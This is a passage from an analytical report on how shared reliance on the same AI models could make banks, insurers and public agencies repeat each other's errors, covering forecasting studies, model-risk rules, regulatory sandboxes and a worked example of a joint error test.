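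The models sometimes made different errors. After an oil price shock around the end of February 2026, Qwen3-235B raised its inflation estimate for February, a month too early. Qwen3-80B kept its March estimate too low, and GPT-5 changed its estimate repeatedly. An institution that compared the three would have had a warning that something was unclear.

In a later test, from July to August 2026, Zhao and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a team of agents, with one doing research and another checking it. The team was slightly more accurate than the consensus, while the same model working alone was less accurate. The team's estimates were also much closer to the consensus, differing from it on average by about a quarter as much as the single model's did. The more accurate team is useful, but it gives less of a second opinion on what economists already think.

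### Expert personas and copies of one model

An institution might try to get variety from a single model by telling it to play different experts. Iadisernia and Camassa tested this at the Bank of Italy in *Prompting for Policy* (2025). They gave 2,368 descriptions of economists and other specialists to GPT-4o and had each persona answer 50 rounds of the ECB's Survey of Professional Forecasters, from 2013 to 2025. About 56 people answer a typical round of the real survey.

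The table shows forecasts for the following year, in percentage points. Spread is the standard deviation among forecasters in a typical round. Error is the average miss of the panel's median forecast in the rounds up to 2023.

| | Spread, personas | Spread, people | Error, personas | Error, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| GDP growth | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
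| Unemployment | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

The forecasts varied little across personas. For all three indicators, at least the middle half of the forecasts were identical in a typical round. A hundred runs without a persona were about as accurate, with a difference of 0.01 percentage points.

The narrow spread was due partly to the model and partly to the shared inputs. Every persona received the same ECB statement and economic data, including past medians from the survey itself. Human forecasters also see these, but they add their own data and models. A fairer test would give each persona different material.

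A persona can also change a model in ways nobody intended. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (Chen, Didisheim and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activity of Google's Gemma 2 model when the researchers told it to be more averse to risk. The instruction also changed many unrelated concepts. When the researchers strengthened it, the model eventually chose the less valuable of two equally risky projects. A panel of personas could therefore disagree because some of them reason badly, which would not help a forecaster.

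Role descriptions had more effect in an experiment with a simulated prediction market. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of the small model Llama 3.1 8B bet on the answers to quiz questions. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using 40 copies made no real difference. The market was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a gap within the margin of error.

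When each copy in the market had a different role, such as sceptic or subject expert, the correlation was 0.44, compared with 0.60 without roles. The effective number of independent copies rose from about 1.6 to 2.1. Roles may have helped more here because a quiz question contains no recent figure for every copy to start from.

The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, so they were not about the future despite the market setting. Each had one right and one wrong answer. This avoids the coin-toss problem, because two people who guessed at random would have uncorrelated errors. But models may have absorbed the same misconceptions from the same texts, so their errors could be less correlated on economic forecasts.

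Begin and colleagues also found that preference optimisation, a common training step, raised the correlation among copies of one 8-billion-parameter model from 0.56 to 0.80. In this step, developers train a model on pairs of answers so that it favours the one that people or another model preferred. This matters to institutions that use the same model, but it doesn't show that different developers' models become more alike. The correlation between models from different families was 0.40, so ten such models would be worth about 2.2 independent forecasters.

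### Human forecasters also miss together

Language models should be compared with real panels of economists, whose forecasts are not independent. In the ECB survey, most forecasts of the following year's inflation were much closer to each other than to the outcome. Their spread was typically 0.24 percentage points, while the median forecast missed by an average of 1.00.

The worst miss was in 2022, when euro area inflation averaged 8.4%. In the survey's last round of 2021, forecasters had expected 1.9%. The ECB's own errors in this period were part of the background to its growing interest in AI, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB looks to AI to better understand inflation after big misses* (2023).

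Roughly, if the shared error is one percentage point and the spread among the people is 0.24, the correlation between two people's errors is about 0.94, and the 56 people are equivalent to only 1.06 independent forecasters. The 2,368 personas, with a spread of 0.04, are equivalent to almost exactly one. By this measure, replacing the people with personas would barely reduce the effective number of independent forecasters.

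But the calculation has the same flaw as Spiro's, because it counts the effect of unforeseen events as a shared error. Part of the 2022 miss came from Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which forecasters could hardly have built into their central estimate the previous autumn. Economists may have copied each other to avoid being blamed for being wrong alone, but these figures don't show whether their misses were similar for that reason or because the same events surprised them all.

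The calculation also leaves out the value of disagreement as a warning to plan for more than one outcome. Even the human spread was far too narrow to cover the inflation of 2022, and a spread of 0.04 would give almost no warning.

A different forecasting method can supply some of the missing disagreement. For the second and fourth quarters of 2025, most or all of the likely range from the ECB's regression forest for core inflation, which excludes energy and food, was above the official projections. Inflation was then 0.2 percentage points higher than projected. Arce and colleagues, who report these results, work at the ECB, and one year is a short record. The forest also learns from past data, so it could miss a kind of shock absent from those data. Still, it gave the ECB's staff a reason to question their projection, and a language model that had read the projection might not have.

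### From a forecast to a reserve and a budget

None of these studies documents an insurer using a language model's forecast to set its reserves, or a finance ministry using one to set its budget. Insurers and finance ministries often start from official or consensus forecasts, so they can share an error without using AI. Language models would add to the problem if both institutions used them to check the official figure and the models mostly repeated it.

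An insurer's reserves are the money it sets aside for claims it has not yet paid. In an invented example, an insurer expects to pay €250 million of claims in each of the next four years, at today's prices. If it assumes 2% inflation a year, it reserves about €1,051 million, ignoring investment income. If inflation is instead 8% in the first year and 2% afterwards, its reserves are about €62 million too low, because the first year's price rise also raises every later payment, and it needs about €1,113 million.

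The same forecast can cause a larger error in a public budget. Suppose a government scheme pays all of the insurance industry's flood losses above €1 billion a year, and the ministry plans for floods that would cost €1.2 billion at today's prices.

| | 2% inflation, as forecast | 8% inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Total flood losses | €1,224 million | €1,296 million |
| Insurers pay | €1,000 million | €1,000 million |
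| Government pays | €224 million | €296 million |

Flood losses are 6% higher than planned, but the government's bill is 32% higher because the insurers' share is capped at €1 billion. Higher prices also bring in more tax, which may cover some of the difference. A shared forecast that overestimated economic growth would be worse for the ministry in this respect, because tax receipts would also fall short.

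The insurers would have to top up their reserves for old claims in the same year and could raise premiums at the next renewal. The ministry would have to find another €72 million in a budget it had already passed.

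## Model risk rules: what each institution is asked to check

Long before language models existed, supervisors had rules on model risk, which is the risk of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. Nearly all of these rules apply to one institution at a time. A bank, insurer or agency tests its own models, records the results and corrects the errors it finds. It can do all of this well without learning whether its remaining errors match those of other institutions.

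The main example in this section is guidance for American banks. On 17 April 2026, three regulators replaced their earlier guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), usually called SR 26-2 after the number of its covering letter. The other two were the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). SR 26-2 does not apply to insurers or disaster agencies, but it is relevant here because it names shared assumptions as a source of risk.

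### How a bank checks a model under SR 26-2

Suppose a bank buys a vendor's statistical model that estimates the value of the homes securing the bank's mortgages. The bank adds the model to its inventory, a list of the models it uses or is developing, with enough information to judge their risks. It then decides how closely to examine the model, based on how much business relies on the estimates and what they are used for.

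Validation normally comes before the bank first uses the model. Reviewers consider whether the design, assumptions and choice of data make sense, and compare the model's estimates with actual sale prices. A bank that needs the model urgently can start using it earlier, with limits on its use or closer monitoring.

SR 26-2 also calls for "effective challenge", which means critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have the standing to get a model changed. After approval, the bank keeps monitoring the model, because changes in the bank's customers or the housing market could make a sound model unreliable.

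Even if the vendor keeps its code and data secret, the regulators advise the bank to find out how the vendor designed the model, what data went into it and how well it performs. If the bank adjusts the model to suit its own business, it should record and justify the changes.

Several of these steps would work less well for a language model. When a model's theory is hard to assess, SR 26-2 suggests alternatives such as benchmarking it against other models. But models from different developers often give the same wrong answers, and benchmarking would miss those errors. Testing on past periods is also unreliable if the model has memorised the outcomes. And a reviewer who is independent of the developers may still use the same base model in the review.

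### Shared assumptions inside one bank

The regulators advise banks to assess aggregate model risk, which comes from links among models such as "reliance on common assumptions, data, or methodologies". For example, a bank might use the same house price index in three models that value homes, predict how many borrowers will default, and calculate how much capital the bank needs. If the index is 10% too high in districts that flood, all three models will understate the danger there. A reviewer with a good inventory of the bank's models can see that all three use the index and ask what would happen if it were wrong.

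Now suppose that ten banks each have one model that uses the index. Each bank's inventory shows a single model with an ordinary data source, so no bank has anything to aggregate. The same fault affects all ten banks, and none of them finds it through its aggregate assessment.

This description of aggregate risk comes almost word for word from SR 11-7, the guidance that SR 26-2 replaced. The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued SR 11-7 in April 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017, according to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The wording is therefore older than the foundation models that now give separate banks more assumptions in common.

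### What the bank guidance leaves out

The regulators excluded generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with little human input. Their stated reason was that both are "novel and rapidly evolving". SR 11-7 had no such exclusion because it predated the technology.

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI but still covers other AI, so it would probably cover TabPFN, a foundation model for tabular data, if a bank used it to predict defaults. The guidance may also apply indirectly to a language model, such as one that reads applicants' incomes from their payslips and supplies them to a conventional model that predicts default. Only the conventional model is in scope, but the quality of its inputs is part of its risk, so a careful reviewer would have a reason to check the incomes against the payslips.

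For tools outside the guidance, the regulators let each bank choose controls through its own risk management. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) points out that bankers must therefore sort out many concerns about AI themselves, especially about agentic AI.

SR 26-2 is also unenforceable: "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

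In April 2026, the OCC wrote that the three agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have issued it by early December.

On 4 November, the OCC announced a framework for its examiners to use when evaluating banks' use of AI. The announcement, *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), takes its title from a recent executive order's name for AI. The framework is mainly for the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 excludes. Under it, examiners should not infer any requirement to aggregate the risks of these systems, whereas SR 26-2 treats aggregation as sound practice for the models it covers. The advice on shared weaknesses is therefore weaker for language models, for which separate banks are especially likely to depend on the same few developers.

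The OCC's framework has a part on vendors. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may also consider interdependencies when it rates the risk of a use, and may include concentrations in its internal reports. These are suggestions, because the framework sets no enforceable standards.

Four federal agencies have also proposed new guidance on managing supplier risk, with comments open until 16 December 2026. *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the guidance is non-binding and should help banks tailor their controls to each supplier relationship. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and their examiners may use a new set of questions and risk tiers for AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting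 AI* (Pape, 2026).

People disagree about whether banks need stricter rules. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some of the tools they need. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach from the federal agencies, which have excluded agentic AI from their guidance.

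### What applies to insurers

The rules for insurers have almost the opposite gap. They generally cover foundation models but don't call for an insurer to check whether its competitors depend on the same one. The table compares two NAIC documents, an opinion from the EU supervisor EIOPA, a guideline from Canada's financial supervisor, and the American actuarial standard on modelling, ASOP No. 56.

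| Document | Whom it concerns | Does it cover foundation models? | Does it ask about dependence shared with other firms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIC model bulletin, 2023 | Insurers in states that adopt it | Yes, as AI systems | No |
| NAIC evaluation tool, draft of August 2026 | Insurers that a state regulator chooses to question | Yes, and it counts generative and agentic models separately | No, but it asks for vendors' names |
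| EIOPA opinion, 2025 | National supervisors and the insurers they oversee | Yes, through the EU AI Act's broad definition of an AI system | Not directly |
| Guideline E-23, in force from May 2027 | Canada's federally regulated banks and insurers | Yes, it includes AI and machine learning | Not directly |
| ASOP No. 56, 2020 | Individual actuaries in the United States | Yes, if the actuary's work relies on one | No, it asks about dependencies within a model |

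Several of these documents create no new legal duties. The NAIC bulletin guides insurers on using AI within existing law. It is not a model law or a regulation, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams*. The evaluation tool is not a certification or a new law, according to Coverager's *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group* (2026). EIOPA's opinion explains how existing insurance law applies to AI that the EU's AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk. It covers home insurance pricing but not life and health insurance pricing, which the Act classes as high-risk.

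The NAIC's tool comes closest to collecting the information needed to compare insurers. Its fifth draft appears in the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), and the association planned to revise it and consider it for adoption at its autumn meeting. One form collects each high-risk model's name, version, vendor, limitations and most recent test date. Another records who supplies the data for the insurer's AI models, including weather records, aerial images and natural hazard data. A regulator could compare completed forms to see whether several insurers buy hazard data from the same company.

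The regulator would find it harder to see that ten insurers use the same base model. The draft defines "externally trained models" as pre-trained models from a third party, but none of its questions uses the term. An insurer that buys a claims tool would name the vendor but could leave out the developer whose model the vendor adapted.

Some tools might not appear on the detailed form, because each insurer sets its own criteria for high risk. The draft's "support" category covers systems that provide information without suggesting a decision. An insurer could put a roof-age model like the one in the earlier example in that category and rate it low-risk. A regulator could object that the model affects what a particular customer pays, which is part of the draft's definition of direct consumer impact.

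Under a separate standard, ASOP No. 56, actuaries who rely on someone else's model should make a reasonable attempt to understand its purpose, how it works, its main dependencies and its limitations. If they can learn little about it, they should disclose how far they relied on it. Actuaries at two competing insurers could both disclose that they rely on the same vendor, but each disclosure would go to the people who use that actuary's work, so it is possible that nobody would read both.

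California will also require insurers to assess how AI, climate risks and cyber threats could affect their finances, according to Insurance Journal's *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers* (2026). An insurer could meet this requirement by considering only its own systems. The state's insurance department is also asking insurers how they use AI, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

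### What applies to public agencies

The White House's Office of Management and Budget set the main AI rules for American federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. The memorandum covers generative AI and requires agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. A use is high-impact if the output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. For high-impact uses, the agency must test the system beforehand, assess its likely effects, monitor it and keep people in a position to intervene.

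A FEMA tool that chose which streets to evacuate would probably meet that definition. A tool that helps a county draft a hazard mitigation plan might not, because local officials write and adopt the final plan. The memorandum does not cover the counties. If all 40 counties in the earlier example bought the same drafting tool privately, no federal AI rule would require them to test it.

A companion memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, tells agencies to avoid vendor lock-in. This helps an agency switch suppliers, but the agency may still not know whether the insurers in its flood districts use the same model.

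Flood maps go through an older kind of review. FEMA generally requires mapmakers to use flood software that a government agency has reviewed and accepted. It also gives communities 90 days to appeal proposed flood levels with technical evidence. An appeal can correct a map where a community has better measurements, but it is less likely to help if the community's consultant uses the same river records as the mapmaker.

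Central banks mostly review their own forecasting models. SR 26-2 applies to the banks that the Federal Reserve supervises, not to the Federal Reserve's own economic forecasts. One outside review took place in 2024, when Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, examined the Bank of England's forecasting after inflation had risen far more than the Bank predicted. Bernanke compared its record with those of other central banks and found that they had made similar errors. This is reassuring about the Bank of England, because it did no worse than its peers, but it is also a reason to investigate shared errors further.

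### Ten complete files

In a hypothetical example, ten institutions, including insurers, banks and a state flood agency, use the same base model to read property reports. Each tests the model on 1,000 of its own reports and finds 20 mistakes, or 2%. Each had set a limit of 3%, so all ten approve the model. Every inventory entry is complete, an independent reviewer has signed every file, and someone checks the results each month.

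The ten institutions then read reports on the same 100,000 houses. Their mistakes could affect different houses if they come from how each institution set up its tool, or the same houses at all ten if they come from the base model.

| Across 100,000 houses | Mistakes fall independently | All ten make the same mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate in each institution's file | 2% | 2% |
| Total mistakes by the ten institutions | 20,000 | 20,000 |
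| Houses that at least one institution misreads | about 18,300 | 2,000 |
| Houses that at least two misread | about 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Houses that all ten misread | none | 2,000 |

The files could be the same in both columns. In the left-hand column, an owner whose report one institution misreads can almost always find another that reads it correctly, but in the right-hand column 2,000 owners cannot. A reviewer who accepts a 2% error rate is judging how much those mistakes would harm one institution, without considering whether another will catch them.

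Real institutions would probably fall between the two columns, because each tailors the model to some extent. The files wouldn't show where between them.

A careful reviewer who saw only one institution's file could still find a weakness worth fixing, for example if 14 of the 20 mistakes involved houses below burned slopes. But the reviewer would not know whether the other nine institutions had the same weakness.

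Even pooling the ten files would not show how often two institutions misread the same report, because each institution tested reports on its own properties and no report appears in two files. Pooling would give 10,000 reports with 200 mistakes, which would narrow the likely range for the error rate from roughly 1.3–3.1% to 1.7–2.3%.

To find out whether their errors are correlated, institutions would have to test their systems on some of the same reports. Two institutions would be enough for a first check. If both read the same 1,000 reports and each misread 20, they would have 0.4 mistakes in common on average if the mistakes were independent. Three or more in common would happen less than 1% of the time. If the base model caused all the mistakes, they would have all 20 in common. Hard reports could also produce an overlap, so the test would show that the institutions make the same mistakes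 but not prove that the base model causes them.

The files also leave out what happens when the developer updates the base model. An update could make all ten validations out of date on the same day. According to NAIC minutes, Imsirovic of AM Best advised insurers to decide beforehand which changes should lead to a new test, and added that getting a vendor to agree to testing rights and notice of important updates can be much harder. Even if all ten institutions retested promptly, their new error rates would not show how many mistakes they share.

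### Whether supervisors should look across institutions

Arguably, supervisors rather than firms should compare institutions' mistakes. A bank can't inspect its competitors' models, and competition law limits what rival insurers can tell each other about prices. The ten institutions in the example would need 45 separate exchanges to compare every pair, whereas a supervisor would need only one list of mistakes from each. On this view, SR 26-2 can reasonably deal with one bank at a time, as long as somebody else compares the banks.

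A supervisor is best placed to make the comparison, as noted in the reply, but can compare only what the institutions record. The rules do not require them to record enough. Each of the ten files would need to include the base model's name and version, and results on a common set of reports. Adding the name and version would take little work, but someone would have to assemble the common reports, remove personal details and keep the reports out of the developers' training data.

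*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that three American regulators, including the Federal Reserve, have questioned banks about their use of advanced models. The questions include whether banks use Chinese-developed technology or AI agents in cyber defence, and whether banks can control increasingly autonomous systems. Comparing the answers could show which banks use the same technology, but it would not show whether those banks make the same mistakes.

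Insurance commissioners are considering a registry for third-party models and data used in underwriting and pricing. Alston & Bird, a law firm, notes that the registry would not license suppliers or relieve insurers of their duty to check them. On 12 August 2026, an NAIC working group reviewed comments on a related framework for third-party data and predictive models in property and casualty insurance, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*. If suppliers had to disclose their base models, commissioners could trace several products to one developer without asking every insurer.

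Even then, the comparison would include only insurers. In the ten-institution example, the state's insurance department could collect the insurers' results and the bank regulators could collect the banks', but neither would normally have authority over the flood agency. Comparing all ten would require an agreement among the supervisors and the agency, or a separate body that monitors the whole system.

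## Sandboxes and system-wide monitoring: who compares institutions

Institutions' mistakes are easiest to compare when the institutions run their models in one place, and some regulators already bring firms together to test AI. In a regulatory sandbox, firms test new products or models with a regulator's help, before or during limited use. Sandboxes in Britain and Hong Kong have hosted dozens of AI projects since 2024, some from insurers. But the results published so far cover each participant separately, and bodies that monitor the whole financial system mostly track which firms use which suppliers.

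### Two British programmes

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms behave, runs one programme for early experiments and another for tools that are nearly ready. According to the FCA's *Supercharged Sandbox*, firms in the first programme work in a secure cloud environment with powerful processors, artificial datasets and expert mentors. The FCA chose 21 organisations from 199 applicants for the second group, which runs from 13 July to 31 December 2026.

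Most of the participants are technology firms, but they also include Scottish Widows, which sells life insurance and pensions, and the Money Advice Trust, a charity. None of the named participants is a public agency. The participants are testing uses such as payments by AI agents, fraud detection and compliance tools. The FCA does not list insurance pricing among the uses.

Retail Banker International reports that the second programme, AI Live Testing, takes place in a controlled live market with real customers. Advai, a specialist AI testing company, helps the firms examine risks and monitor their tools. FCA (2026) names Homeprotect, a home insurer, in the first group and Scottish Widows in both groups. The second group also includes Barclays, UBS and the credit reference company Experian. Its members are testing investment support, credit score advice and checks for money laundering, among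 other uses.

The FCA plans to publish examples of good and poor practice later in 2026 and an evaluation of AI Live Testing in early 2027. It has not announced a comparison of participants' errors, and its selection criteria would make one difficult. For the Supercharged Sandbox, it asks whether a product is "materially differentiated from existing market practice". This is a sensible way to encourage new ideas, but a fraud detector and a payment agent, for example, don't handle the same cases, so their errors can't be compared case by case.

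### Hong Kong's sandbox and its results

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, runs its sandbox with Cyberport, a technology park that supplies the computing power. Ten banks took part in the first group, and the HKMA selected 20 for the second (HKMA, 2025). In March 2026 the banking, securities, insurance and pension regulators expanded the programme to other financial firms (HKMA, SFC, IA and MPFA, *Joint Circular on the Expansion of Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox*, 2026).

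The first cohort of Hong Kong's expanded GenA.I. sandbox has 30 financial institutions and 36 projects, according to HKMA's *First cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox++*. (Re)in Asia's *Insurers join Hong Kong’s GenA.I. Sandbox for the first time* (2026) names the five insurers as AXA, BOC Group Life, FWD, HSBC Life and Manulife. The planned tests include insurance claims, and MPFA's *List of selected participants for the first cohort of the GenA.I. Sandbox++* (2026) gives examples such as detecting altered medical documents. No disaster agency or other public body is on the list. The regulators announced the cohort in August 2026, with technical trials to start later that year.

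HKMA's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025) gives the most detailed results, which come from the first group of banks. One bank used Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, to draft reports of suspicious transactions. With better prompts alone, the drafts scored below 0.02 on two measures of overlap with expert-written text, where 1 is the best possible score. After the bank fine-tuned the model on 1,000 examples, the drafts scored above 0.86. Other banks reported large time savings, including a reduction from a day to about five minutes for one task. Each bank used its own data and measures, and none of the case studies compares one bank's errors with another's.

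One bank's method could conceal a shared error. The bank trained a small model to find investment opportunities in financial news, using explanations written by a larger language model. It then tested the small model on 500 articles, with a language model as judge, and counted "hits" by comparing the small model's answers with a large model's analysis. If the large model overlooked an industry that a flood would harm, the test would not penalize the small model for overlooking it too.

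### Whether a sandbox makes its participants more alike

The FCA announced that participants in the second Supercharged Sandbox group can use Anthropic's Claude, including its coding tool Claude Code, and NVIDIA computing infrastructure. The stated purpose is to speed up development, so a finished product need not contain Claude. The participants' code could still share faults, as the programs did in the earlier experiment with coding agents. Firms that test on the same artificial dataset could also miss the same kind of case if the dataset lacks it.

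Nobody has measured the effect on the market, but it is probably small for now because the group is small, its members build different products, and participants in AI Live Testing use a wide range of models.

Hong Kong went further by offering banks a common model. Caproasia reports that InvestLM, a financial language model from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, would be available through the sandbox, and that the HKMA encouraged banks to consider fine-tuning it. The HKMA also favours proposals that other institutions could copy, so a successful test may spread one design across the industry.

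Published advice can have a similar effect. The HKMA describes a bank that set its model's temperature, which controls how random the output is, to between 0.1 and 0.3 so that the model would invent fewer answers. At zero, a model always picks the most probable next word, so two banks with the same model, prompt and documents would make nearly all the same mistakes. A low temperature is a reasonable choice for each bank, but it removes one of the few differences between them.

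On a common platform, the regulator could also ask every participant to run the same test cases with little extra work.

### Europe's delayed sandboxes

The EU's AI Act requires each member state to have at least one AI sandbox. CMS's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes these as supervised environments for providers, roughly the companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own name. The original deadline was 2 August 2026. A year earlier, only Spain had a sandbox running and 16 countries had announced no plans, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026). Spain's sandbox has hosted 12 high-risk systems.

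In June 2026 the EU postponed the deadline to 2 August 2027. The law that did so also allows the EU's AI Office to run an EU-level sandbox, as the law firm CMS explains. Start-ups and other smaller companies would have priority there, according to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

The focus on providers could help catch a fault before it spreads. If ten insurers planned to buy the same claims tool, its vendor could test it once in a sandbox and correct a mistake that all ten would otherwise inherit. But the test would not show whether a rival vendor's tool makes the same mistake. An insurer would need to know that before buying the second tool as a check on the first.

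### What system-wide monitors can count

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, has studied how they could monitor AI across many firms. *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) draws on a survey of FSB members that received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most respondents collected data on how widely firms use AI, but only a few collected data on whether AI makes firms act alike in financial markets. Fewer than half collected monitoring data every year, and none collected it more often.

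The FSB found no direct measure of such correlation that authorities could yet use, so it proposed indirect ones. The most relevant is the number of institutions using each popular pre-trained model, along with the model's features and training data sources.

Suppose six of ten insurers use model A, three use model B and one uses model C. Of the 45 pairs of insurers, 18 share a model. In a second market, all ten use different models, so no pair does. Errors in the second market could still be highly correlated, although it looks much safer by this count. If the correlation were about 0.65, as in the earlier résumé test, its ten models would be equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. A supervisor can therefore use model counts to decide where to look for shared errors, but not to estimate how many there are.

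Counts of third-party models may be unreliable. The FSB reports that some firms classify a supplier's model as their own once they have modified it, while others still call it a third-party model. Ten insurers that fine-tuned the same base model could therefore report ten internally developed models.

The FSB notes that there is still little evidence that AI-driven correlation affects markets. It cites a study that found changes in trading volume and price movements during ChatGPT outages. The study suggests that some investors rely on ChatGPT, but not that it leads them to make the same mistakes. FSB (2026), a consultation on good practice in AI adoption, addresses its 12 proposed practices to financial institutions and their managers, so most of the work would again fall to each institution separately.

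The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole. Erasmus School of Economics' *Does AI create new systemic risks in finance?* summarises a report by members of the ESRB's scientific advisory committee and their co-authors, who identify 11 features of AI that affect systemic risk. They treat concentration among AI providers and uniformity among models as separate features, much as Zurich and St. Gallen separate concentration risk from correlation risk. They think existing regulatory tools are largely sufficient but need adjusting, and they recommend more transparency about AI in financial products and stronger supervisory capacity. Both would help a supervisor compare institutions' errors.

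Some of this research is about a different danger. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI and financial stability that the European Central Bank also issued as a working paper, cites a large literature on bank runs and withdrawals from investment funds. In a run, each investor's best decision depends on what the others do, so investors can cause a crisis even if each has correctly predicted the others' behaviour. By contrast, the accuracy of an insurer's flood estimate doesn't depend on what its competitors believe.

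The difference also affects an argument against worrying about AI and herding. Kerbl's *Good AI, bad for banks?* compares reports by five financial institutions, all of which list herding as a risk. Kerbl doubts that AI would make it much worse, because investors have different portfolios and appetites for risk, and because each purchase raises the price, which makes the next identical purchase less attractive. The first reason also applies to insurers, since their pricing formulas differ. The second does not apply to how they read documents, because one insurer misreading the age of a roof does not make the next less likely to misread it.

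In July 2026 a review for the FCA led by Sheldon Mills recommended that the regulator consider within three to six months whether its powers should extend to AI models now outside them, according to *Financial Services’ AI Dangers Highlighted by Regulator’s Review* (Seers, 2026). The main concern was consumers, more than a quarter of whom trust tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, but Mills also warned about firms' reliance on a few technology providers. The FCA doesn't have to follow the recommendation. If its powers were extended, it might be able to ask a developer directly about faults that affect several firms, but it would still have to compare the firms' own tools to see which faults reached customers.

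### Why supplier rules concentrate on outages

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) allows supervisors to designate critical technology suppliers and oversee them directly. The European supervisory authorities published the first list in November 2025. It named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The list covers technology suppliers in general, though some of the 19 belong to groups that develop AI models. In Britain, the Treasury decides which suppliers to designate under a regime that began in January 2025. A year later, it had not designated any.

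Both regimes mainly cover whether a supplier can keep its services running, withstand cyberattacks and recover from failures. If a supplier promises that its model will be available 99.9% of the time, which allows almost nine hours of downtime a year, supervisors can check whether it kept that promise. A model that is always available but misreads 1% of flood reports would still meet the target, because misreadings don't count as downtime.

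DORA also covers data integrity, meaning protection from corruption and unauthorised changes. But a language model can misread a report even when no one has altered the report or the model. The focus on outages is also practical, because a supervisor can recognise a wrong answer only by knowing the right one.

Designating a model developer could still be useful, because supervisors could ask it which financial firms depend on each version of a model and when it plans to replace that version. They would then know which firms to test together.

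### A joint test with 500 cases

None of the sandboxes or monitoring bodies described here compares institutions' errors case by case. The following example uses invented numbers to show how a regulator could.

Seven insurers, two banks and a state flood agency take part. Each runs its usual tool on the same 500 property files from past floods. Each file contains only what people knew before the flood, such as an inspection report, the height of the ground floor and readings from the nearest river gauge. The tool must predict whether water entered the building, which the regulator already knows.

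Two simple formulas and four human experts assess the same files. One formula predicts flooding whenever the ground floor is less than a set height above the river. The experts work without language models, because using them might lead the experts to repeat the tools' mistakes. Each expert needs about two working weeks, at ten minutes a file.

The regulator uses the formulas and experts to judge how hard each file was, because estimating difficulty from the ten tools themselves could hide their shared faults, as in the earlier example of ten copies of one language model. For simplicity, suppose all ten tools fail equally often within each group of files.

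| How many of the six formulas and experts were wrong | Files | Failures per tool | Shared failures expected by chance, per pair of tools | Actual shared failures, per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 12 | 0.5 | 8 |
| One or two | 150 | 15 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Three or more | 50 | 20 | 8 | 9 |
| Total | 500 | 47 | 10 | 21 |

The expected number of shared failures in each row is the square of the number of failures per tool, divided by the number of files. If the regulator treated all 500 files as equally difficult, it would expect 4.4 shared failures per pair of tools. Allowing for difficulty raises the expected number to 10, but a typical pair shares 21.

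The correlation that remains after allowing for difficulty is

ρ = (actual shared failures − expected shared failures) / sum of n × p × (1 − p)

Here n is the number of files in a group and p is the tools' failure rate in that group. The sum over the three groups is about 37, so ρ is (21 − 10) / 37, or about 0.30. Without the adjustment, ρ would be 0.39. By the effective-number formula, the ten tools are equivalent to about 2.7 independent ones with the adjustment and 2.2 without it.

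About two thirds of the unexplained shared failures are in the first row. Every formula and expert got those files right, so the files contained enough information to predict the outcome. The regulator would read the files that several tools got wrong and might find that most involved houses below burned slopes. It could then ask some of the institutions to repeat the test with another base model. If the shared failures disappeared, changing models would be worth considering.

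Now suppose a typical pair had shared only 10 failures. The adjusted correlation would be zero, so the regulator would have little reason to recommend changing supplier. The unadjusted correlation would still be 0.13, making the ten tools equivalent to only 4.6 independent ones. An insurer setting its capital or a government setting its reserve would have to allow for those joint failures, whatever caused them.

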